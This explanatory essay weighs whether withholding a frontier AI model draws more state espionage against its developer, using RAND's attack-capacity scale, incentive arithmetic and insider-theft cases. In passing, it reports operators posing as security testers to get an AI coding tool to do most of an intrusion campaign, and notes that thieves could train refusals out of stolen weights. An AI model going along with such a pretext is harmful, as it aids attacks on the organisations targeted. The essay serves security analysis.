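# Does withholding a frontier AI model increase state espionage against its developer?

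## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as an increase?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and they normally offer each new model to the public after testing it themselves. Withholding means not making a finished model generally available. The developer may keep it secret, shelve it, or announce it and give access only to selected users. The claim is that a developer who withholds a very capable model attracts more espionage from foreign states than if it had released the same model.

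### What there is to steal

The obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. It singled out the weights because they condense the computing power, data and technique that went into the model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

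A frontier model's weights are a file, some terabytes in size, that a thief can copy. The copy works as well as the original, whereas someone with the blueprints for a rival's chip plant still has to buy the machines and train the staff. The original file also stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief needs chips to run the copy and must know the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy.

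Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and contrasts them with weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability at once, while stolen secrets give it the capacity to build models and remain useful over several generations, provided it has the computing power, data and engineers to use them. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

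Secrets are also far smaller than model weights, and an engineer can memorize a kilobyte of them. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) compares a monthly leak of about one kilobyte of important secrets with two terabytes of weights. Dean calls this a factor of about a million, but his own figures make it two billion.

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. It can use distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs, and this requires only enough access to send the first model a great many questions. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency, warned that China-based companies do this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

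Whether withholding a model increases espionage depends partly on whether distillation counts as espionage. RAND includes it in its list of 38 attack routes. Withholding a model mostly prevents distillation, so on RAND's broad count it could reduce espionage overall. It is clearer to treat distillation separately and define espionage as the covert pursuit of weights or secrets. If a state that can no longer distil a model sends hackers to steal it instead, that hacking counts as an increase.

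### Four ways to withhold a model

Developers use their best models before anyone else does. This internal deployment, in which staff and company systems work with a model often before or without public release, goes on for weeks or months according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before it announced the model. Almost every frontier model therefore passes through a spell in which only its maker has it. The claim about espionage concerns models for which that spell does not end in the usual way, and there are several ways it can fail to end:

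- The developer keeps a secret internal model. Staff use it and outsiders do not know that it exists. A foreign service has to find out about it before it can decide to go after it.
- The developer announces the model but limits it to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Foreign services then know roughly what the model can do, or what its maker says it can do, and the selected users have access that a spy might take over.
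- The developer shelves a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra according to press reports of September 2026. The weights remain in storage, and staff may or may not go on using them.
- The developer halts development, and its best model sits unused even inside the company. That developer is then producing nothing newer to make the stored weights obsolete.

These cases differ in what a foreign intelligence service knows and in how many places the weights are in use. RAND lists five settings where a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, the public interface that customers use, and installations run by other organisations on their own premises. Withholding removes the public interface. A developer that keeps a secret model for internal use still has to defend research and internal deployment, whereas after a complete halt it may have little more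 than a storage system to defend. Findings about one kind of withholding therefore may not apply to another.

### How hard a state can try

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. Each class has a maximum budget for a single operation.

| Class of operation | Comparable to | Duration | Budget up to | Matching level |
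|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempt | one person with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic effort | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access and fewer resources | several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, standard state operation | 100 people from several professions | a year | $10 million | SL4 |
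| OC5, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND includes recruiters of human sources and specialists in physical entry, as well as hackers, in the top two classes. It assumes that a state can offer these people legal cover and intercept communications for them.

A class describes an operation, not the country behind it, and the same intelligence service runs both standard and top-priority operations. The two differ mostly in how many a state can run. RAND says that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out standard state operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5, the top-priority class, covers only the handful of operations to which the most capable states give their greatest effort. At the maximum budget for each class, one top-priority operation costs as much as a hundred standard ones. A state can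 therefore target an AI company with a standard operation without giving up much, but to make the company a top priority, it probably has to drop another target or at least pass over another candidate.

So the question about withholding is largely whether it moves a developer from RAND's fourth class of operation to the fifth, OC5. But RAND describes its classes as thresholds along a continuum, so espionage could also increase without any single operation crossing into OC5. A state could spend twice as much on a developer, for example, or a second state could join in.

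The move would matter to the defender. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each of 38 attack routes, and turned the answers into scores from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). The top two classes score the same on 14 routes, including tricking employees, where both get a 5. The top class scores higher on the other 24. The gap is two points on six of these, including reaching networks with no outside connection and getting an agent hired as an employee. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and they cover steps towards the weights, not the chance of a completed theft.

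The security levels are less precise than their numbering suggests. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority ones, and in 2024 it judged SL5 not yet possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety commitments, notes that "likely" has no probability attached. Dean gives a probability for his own forecast, a 95% chance of holding off an attempt to take the weights in under two months. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

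Even so, the scale is now in common use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the scale's lower classes to describe criminals, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply all five classes to algorithmic secrets.

### The comparison that matters

The claim is a counterfactual. It compares what happens with what would have happened if the developer had made the other choice:

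added effort = effort if the developer withholds the model − effort if it releases the model

The increase is the effort states put into spying on the developer when it withholds a model, minus the effort they would have put in anyway. Both amounts are for the same model on the same date. Effort can be measured in people, money or number of operations, or more crudely by RAND's class. If the difference is zero or negative, the claim is false, however much spying there is.

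"Release" has to mean ordinary commercial release, in which customers use the model over the internet and the developer keeps the weights. If the developer published the weights, nobody would need to steal them. The comparison would then be trivial, because the baseline for weight theft would be zero and any withheld model would show an increase.

The comparison that people are tempted to make is between a strong model that a developer withheld and a weaker one that it had released earlier. Writing E for effort, the difference between those two breaks into parts:

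E(strong, withheld) − E(weak, released) = [E(strong, withheld) − E(strong, released)] + [E(strong, released) − E(weak, released)]

Espionage may increase after a developer withholds a stronger model because withholding leads spies to add effort, or because a better model is a more attractive target whether or not it is released. In an invented example, a foreign service runs two operations a year against a developer with an ordinary released model. Against a much stronger model, it would run five if the developer released it and six if the developer withheld it. An observer who sees operations rise from two to six might attribute all four extra operations to withholding, which caused only one. If the service would instead run four operations against the withheld model, withholding would have reduced spying by one operation, but the observer would still see it double.

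The mistake is hard to avoid because developers do not choose at random which models to withhold. They withhold those they consider most dangerous, which are the ones a foreign service would want most anyway. If states are also growing more interested in AI each year, any before-and-after comparison will show a rise, even if withholding has no effect. Releasing the model would also have brought publicity, so only the attention beyond that is an effect of withholding.

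Attention to a withheld model is weak evidence of increased espionage against its developer, as Chinese reactions to Anthropic's Mythos show. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in China of a closed American model that the country cannot access. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But Chen was writing about the threat of attacks on China. His remarks don't show whether his ministry is spying more on the developers, or whether it would care less about Mythos if anyone could buy access.

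No published study appears to measure added espionage effort. It can't be measured directly, because a developer either releases a model on a given date or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Indirect measures are poor. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known incidents would therefore miss most of the relevant operations, and a year without a reported theft is weak evidence that nobody tried. Better evidence would be a change in an intelligence service's tasking records in the weeks after a developer announces that it will hold a model back, or a developer's logs of intrusion attempts around two models of similar strength, only one of which it released. Neither seems to be available, which leaves arguments from incentives, expert judgement, and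 a few cases.

### Attempts, successes and what a success is worth

More espionage attempts can leave the chance of theft almost unchanged if the developer's defences are already weak. If each attempt to steal the weights succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, going from one attempt to ten raises that chance from 10% to about 65%. When p is 90%, the same increase raises it from 90% to almost 100%. A move from OC4 to OC5 differs from an increase in the number of attempts because it raises p itself.

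The formula suits weights better than secrets. A state gains little from a second copy of the same weights, but a developer keeps producing new secrets, so an agent who reports every month keeps adding to the loss.

The value of a successful theft depends on the receiving state's chips, its engineers and its willingness to rely on what it has stolen. Withholding a model might attract more attempts but make each less likely to succeed, because a developer with no customers to serve can disconnect the weights from the internet. It might also make a success less valuable, because nobody outside the company has ever operated the model. The number of attempts matters to someone who worries about espionage for its own sake, but the military or commercial balance between states depends on how much usable capability the thief gains.

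### The two positions

Those who accept the claim argue that a foreign state can buy access to a released model, study it and perhaps distil it, but can get a withheld model only by stealing it. Withholding may also signal that the model is valuable, because a company that gives up revenue from a finished product presumably believes it has something extraordinary. On this view, a developer that had been the target of one of a hundred or more standard operations becomes one of the few top-priority targets.

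Those who reject the claim argue that espionage has little room to increase because the leading developers are already top-priority targets. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* of October 2026. Critics also argue that a stolen model that was never deployed is hard to run and trust, and that a rival state would rather build its own. If the developers already face top-priority operations, withholding a model adds almost no espionage effort, whatever a stolen model is worth. Doubts about running or trusting the model reduce effort only if the foreign service shares them when it sets its priorities. A service that overestimates the model's value will still spend heavily to steal it.

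## Why might withholding make a developer a top target?

Most of the published arguments that withholding makes a developer a top target come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney write that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before the public can. Those systems may be well ahead of anything on sale, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Acharya and Delaney call them a "prime target" for sophisticated attackers, including states.

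The same two researchers went further in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), arguing that a state that steals models only after their public release remains a fast follower, and that to reach the front it would have to steal internal models as soon as they exist. They put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion and note that it needs chips that American export controls aim to keep from rivals, so stealing a model could be far more attractive than building one. They think China's energy supply and willingness to build at scale could tip the technological balance in its favour if it stole a system that could automate AI research.

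*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes how Beijing might use a stolen unreleased model in military and cyber operations or for AI research. Chinese companies could also distil it into smaller, cheaper models, which would help them get round the chip controls.

These three pieces are not independent. The web page for IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists them together, and two have the same authors. All three argue from incentives, and none reports a change in spying after a developer withheld a model. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the New York Times reported in December 2026 that foreign spies were targeting American AI companies more often, but linked the increase to the AI boom.

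The argument about internal models applies equally to a developer that releases on schedule. The case that withholding increases espionage therefore requires a reason why a foreign service would try harder when a model is not released. Four possible reasons are that the service loses its other ways of using the model, learns that the model is valuable, fears what it cannot test, and has longer to prepare.

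### What a thief gains

A state that fails to steal a model still has its best alternative, which might be renting the model, using a weaker one or building its own. A successful theft is worth only the improvement on that alternative:

gain from theft = chance of success × (value of the stolen model − value of the best alternative) − cost

Withholding a model lowers the value of a state's best alternative to stealing it. If nothing else changes, the state's expected gain from theft rises by that drop in value multiplied by the chance that the theft succeeds.

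Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $500 million to a foreign state, and that the state can get $450 million of that by renting it. Stealing the model would add only $50 million. A standard state operation costs $10 million, RAND's maximum for the class, and has a 10% chance of success. On average, the state would lose $5 million by trying (10% of $50 million, minus $10 million). If the developer withholds the model and the best alternative is an older one worth $200 million, stealing the withheld model would add $300 million. The state would then gain $20 million on average (10% of $300 million, minus $10 million), which makes theft financially reasonable.

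The same figures don't justify a top-priority operation. At RAND's maximum budget of $1 billion and a 50% chance of success, the stolen model would have to be worth $2 billion more than the best alternative to break even. An operation might cost less, but the developer would also have to offer a better return than the target it displaced.

A state would not reach that threshold if it saw the model only as a way to save the cost of a $1 billion training run. It would have to expect a large military advantage or a lasting lead in AI. Beijing shows some sign of thinking in these terms. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, as saying that Beijing increasingly regards the cyber capabilities of China's own models as strategic assets.

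Faster AI research is the motive most likely to produce so large a gap. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, finds several other motives weak. A state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale. Weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind.

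Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing a model before its release if the model significantly speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally to make research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps overtake the leader. Without that effect, he thinks the model may be less valuable to steal. Banerjee describes his post as hastily written, and it lists possible motives rather than findings about what any state wants.

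Developers have their own reason to withhold a model that automates research: selling it would help competitors catch up, as the AI Frontiers article points out. Some of the attention such a model attracts would therefore have come even if the developer had released it.

### When nobody can rent the model

While a model is on sale, a foreign government can often use it even if the developer does not serve its country. Chinese companies that distil American models get access through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, proxies known as "transfer stations", and subscriptions shared among teams, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). These routes would work just as well for a government. They all depend on the developer selling access to somebody,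 so withholding the model closes them all. The natural historical parallel is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, whose product no foreign government could buy.

States use released American models when they can. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. To get Claude to help, the operators posed as employees of security firms testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

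Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes military users. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user, probably connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer, had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system intended for the Chinese navy. Russian spies used Claude to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

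Domestic security agencies use AI assistants too. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a single religious affairs intelligence office in China that used to need many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

These users presumably chose Claude because they found it better or more convenient than Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* suggested about the military projects. If so, they would lose something when a developer withheld its next model, but it's much less clear that they would turn to theft. The air-defence researcher could have relied on another model that was already running alongside Claude on an internal network. An engineer who designs torpedo defences cannot order a break-in at an AI company. A spy agency would have to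 adopt the engineer's need as its own task and rank it above others. The Russian group is a more plausible thief, since it already breaks into foreign networks and steals technical secrets.

Renting also has drawbacks that give a state reason to steal even a released model. Anthropic banned the accounts it discovered, and its safeguards blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was developing missiles. An American company saw the air-defence researcher's work, including the Taiwan scenario. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy, and Banerjee notes that a thief could train away its refusals.

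A thief inside the developer's network might not need to do that. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the variants that companies keep for their own use, including models without safety guardrails and models fine-tuned to maximise dangerous abilities. But companies make such variants of released models too. Withholding a model takes the most from users who were content to rent it. It takes little from military users who need secrecy or an unrestricted model, because renting never met those needs well.

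Losing access to a model would change an intelligence service's priorities only if no competitor sells a close equal, since the service could otherwise use that model with little loss. The state's own models must also be well behind the withheld one. And the service must expect to be shut out for a long time, because a state that expects a release in two months can wait.

### What an announcement gives away

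An intelligence service decides how much effort to put into stealing a model based on how valuable it thinks the model is. A developer can raise that estimate by announcing a model and declaring it too dangerous to sell.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published examples of what the model could do, including finding a flaw in the media software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, quotes a technology commentator who said Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". ChinaTalk found few Chinese observers who loudly doubted the company's claims. A foreign intelligence service could have noticed even earlier, because in late March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior American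 officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

Withholding a model is more convincing evidence of its value than boasting about it, because the developer gives up revenue. Anthropic gave up less than it appeared to, since it planned to charge the selected companies $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used the $100 million in credits it gave them. The same Chinese commentator saw the limited release partly as a statement about pricing power. A developer might also withhold a model because of a chip shortage or because the model misbehaves, and neither reason makes the model more attractive to steal.

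An ordinary release also reveals a lot about a model, because the developer publishes test results and a foreign intelligence service can run its own tests. A refusal to sell additionally shows that the developer, which knows the model best, considers it dangerous. This would make the developer a higher-priority target only if the service trusted that judgement and had previously underrated the model. A service that already has good sources in the company would learn little from the refusal.

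If the developer keeps the model secret, states have no announcement to react to. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Attack Surface AI recounts that a misconfigured content management system made information about Mythos Preview public in March 2026, earlier than Anthropic intended.

### Fear of a model that nobody can test

A foreign intelligence service that can't rent a model has to guess what the model can do instead of measuring it, and may assume the worst.

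Uncertainty about a model's value would lead an intelligence service to spend more on stealing it if the service gave extra weight to the worst case, as defence planners often do, or if finding out the truth would help it protect its own country. A service that went only by average value would spend the same on a model equally likely to be worth $1 billion or nothing as on one certain to be worth $500 million.

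Anthropic shared Mythos with companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The programme excluded Chinese firms. Chinese banks, energy companies and government offices run much of the same software, and Chinese analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned, in comments translated by ChinaTalk, that these organisations would have to find and fix the flaws without help. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, expected that trailing developers would struggle even to learn how the best models work once those models leave the market.

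But a frightened government may not need the weights. It mainly wants to know how strong the model is and which flaws the model has found, and it could learn that from test results or a list of vulnerabilities. An informant at one of the Glasswing companies, such as Apple or Cisco, might supply both. Spying on those companies for this purpose would be a consequence of withholding, but not espionage against Anthropic.

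Fear therefore seems more likely to lead to a few extra standard operations than to a top-priority attempt to steal the weights. Officials would make that larger effort only if they took the worst case seriously and believed that having the model would protect them better than spending the same money on defence. They might believe this if they thought only an equally strong model could find the flaws in time.

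### Time to prepare

When a developer releases a model on the usual schedule, spies have little time to steal it while it is exclusive. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. RAND describes standard state operations as lasting up to a year and top-priority ones as taking years, so an intelligence service that started from nothing when Anthropic finished the model would probably have needed longer.

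Withholding a model gives a state more time to steal it while it is still exclusive. Ding and Anderson reported that Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview out of general release in November 2026, seven months after announcing it. An espionage operation that would make no sense against a model due for release in weeks might make sense against one that stays exclusive for most of a year.

Stealing the withheld model becomes less valuable as the rival state's own models improve. China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Cipher Brief piece gave an older estimate of seven to ten months. In the invented example, the gap between the withheld model and the best alternative was worth $300 million. If Chinese developers closed it at a steady rate over six and a half months, a theft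 after three months would be worth about $160 million, and a theft after a year would be worth nothing. The real lead could be longer if American developers keep their best models out of the comparison.

The extra time thus helps a thief only if the model keeps its lead for longer than the operation takes. An intelligence service that already has an agent or a hidden connection inside the company can easily meet that condition, because it may need only weeks. But it gained that access before the developer withheld anything, so the work of getting in doesn't count as an increase in espionage caused by withholding.

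Withholding might still affect when the service uses its access. Banerjee suggests that an attacker may have only "one chance", because a developer would tighten its security after a theft, though he would not be surprised if attackers had many. A state that expected only one chance would not use it to steal a model it could rent. It might instead steal a withheld model that accelerates AI research, or wait for a better one.

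## Are the leading developers already targeted as hard as possible?

If foreign states already spy on a developer as hard as they can, withholding a model can't make them spy harder. Evidence that they do would therefore settle the question without an estimate of what a stolen model is worth.

But one state may be spying as hard as it can on one target while other states, or other targets, leave room for more. China could be doing all it can against OpenAI while Russia or Saudi Arabia has barely started. An intelligence service could also be doing all it can to learn a developer's algorithmic secrets but very little to copy its weights. The argument rules out any increase only if every capable state is already at its limit against the developer in question. If only China is, the argument still covers the rival that worries American officials most, but other states could spy more.

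### What insiders and officials have said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 that he assumed foreign intelligence services considered Anthropic and other developers high-priority targets and had already obtained some sensitive information, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He named China, and thought the services mainly wanted algorithmic secrets, sometimes only a few lines of code.

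Amodei would know about incidents at his own company, but he described an assumption and gave no example. He had reasons to stress the threat, since he was asking the government for help against spies and has long wanted strict controls on chip exports to China. His remarks are fair evidence that Anthropic expects states to spy on it. We can't tell from them how much effort those states make, because a developer could rank high among targets for standard operations without being one of the few top-priority targets.

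Jacob Coxon made a more specific claim with less support. He said he was 90% sure that China has spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where he spent three years on model training research. He offered no evidence, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese report based on the South China Morning Post. Infobae reports that he said people inside the companies talk about the subject, sometimes as a joke. He named no suspects and admitted that he was not an expert on security procedures.

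Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed very irresponsible. The claim casts suspicion on many people. UDN cites an estimate that researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States. Triolo's criticism is a reason not to make such a claim without proof, but it doesn't show that the companies are free of spies.

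Even if Coxon is right, China may not be making its greatest effort. RAND's description of a standard state operation already includes people who recruit human sources. Coxon also complains that the companies don't run background checks on their staff. A spy's presence reveals less about the state's priorities when placing one is easy.

Officials have spoken mostly about technology companies in general. In 2023 the heads of the intelligence services of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned at Stanford University that authoritarian governments were trying to steal these companies' secrets, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* (2026). In October 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National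 Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). But the FBI's priority could reflect many ordinary operations as easily as a few exceptional ones.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts, also concludes that developers face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. Several of the researchers who wrote it work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations. Their conclusion would hold even if states ran only standard operations, because those already have a hundred people and a year to work with.

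### Known thefts and intrusions

Attack Surface AI notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. The account doesn't mention state involvement, so the incident is better evidence of weak defences at the time than of foreign espionage.

The best documented theft took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and continued for about a year. He took more than 2,000 pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, including designs for its own AI chips, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). During that time a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer.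 He later founded his own company in China, and in late 2023 he applied to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits experts from abroad.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. It lasted about seven months. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

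The American government still treats the theft as a foreign threat. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Ding case shows that one employee could take valuable secrets from a leading developer for a year. The evidence at trial makes him look more like an entrepreneur hoping for state support than an agent following state orders. An intelligence service that saw how easily he took the secrets might conclude that it didn't need to make a special effort either.

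In the newest case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors later said that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

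Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for the Saudi government. Prosecutors reply that they are still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that in early December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors were asking the court to revoke.

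If the prosecutors' suspicions are correct, Saudi Arabia is spying on OpenAI, but apparently not for its models. Alfozan repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to court filings described in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. His methods don't suggest a top-priority operation either. The FBI says he asked a chatbot how to build, hide and remotely access a recording device, according to HuffPost Greece's *ΗΠΑ*.

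American prosecutors accuse people of working for foreign governments when they think they can prove it. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted a Russian man for spying on employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Russian National Indicted Over Silicon Valley Spy Plot*. The charges include acting as an agent of a foreign government, according to the Justice Department statement in RedState's *DOJ Says Russian National Harassed, Surveilled Tech-Defense Firm As Foreign Agent* (2026). But his alleged handlers chose that company because it had helped Ukraine. Prosecutors have not charged Ding or Alfozan with acting as foreign agents.

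These cases show that people steal secrets from leading developers and that states may be behind some of the thefts. None of them looks like an operation with a thousand people and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such operations could exist without appearing in these cases, because the best-resourced spies are the least likely to end up in court. But the cases don't prove that developers are already targeted as hard as possible.

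### Signs that spying is still growing

According to IANS, a New York Times investigation in December 2026 found that spying on American AI companies was increasing, and named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. A member of Google's security team said that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance or seduction to obtain secrets, had almost doubled in a year, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*. Many involved staff in Google's AI division.

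Growth in espionage attempts counts against the argument that effort is already at its maximum. If spies made twice as many approaches this year as last, they weren't making as many as they could last year. Defenders could reply that states have only now reached their limit, but they would need a reason to think the growth has stopped.

The growth is uncertain because companies that look harder for spies find more of them. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22, according to *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence?* (CzechCrunch, 2026). An engineer who has learned to suspect friendly strangers at the gym will report an encounter that a colleague would have forgotten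 two years earlier.

A broader official count rose much more slowly. According to Key4biz, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at American contractors, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, about 7% more than the year before. The count covers companies and universities with security clearances, so a much steeper rise at a few AI developers might not show up in the total.

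### Why services ration their best assets

A top-priority operation uses up assets that an intelligence service can't quickly replace, which is one reason even the most capable states run so few. Services don't publish how they allocate these assets, but their incentives are fairly clear for undisclosed software flaws and placed insiders.

An undisclosed flaw is a mistake in a program that its maker doesn't know about. Each time an intelligence service uses one to break into a network, the victim may notice. The maker then repairs the program, and the service can no longer use the flaw against anyone who installs the repair. The expected loss from using a flaw is therefore the chance of exposing it multiplied by its value in later operations.

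In the earlier invented example, a stolen model was worth $50 million more than the best alternative if the developer released it and $300 million more if the developer withheld it. Suppose a particular flaw would raise the chance of theft from 10% to 20%. The flaw is worth $50 million in other operations, and using it carries a 30% risk of exposure, so the expected cost of using it is $15 million. Using it would add $5 million to the expected gain if the model were released (10% of $50 million) and $30 million if it were withheld (10% of $300 million). The service would therefore use the flaw against the withheld model but save it for something else if the model were released.

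Withholding a model can increase the effort that states put into spying on its developer, because an intelligence service that holds its best tools in reserve can decide to use them when a target becomes more valuable.

Insiders are scarce for different reasons. A service may need years to recruit someone or get its own agent hired, and that person can usually see only part of one company's work. If the company catches the insider, the service loses its source, and the company will probably watch everyone else more closely. A cautious service might therefore have an informant report on research for years without asking for anything as risky as copying weights, though it could take that risk for a sufficiently valuable model.

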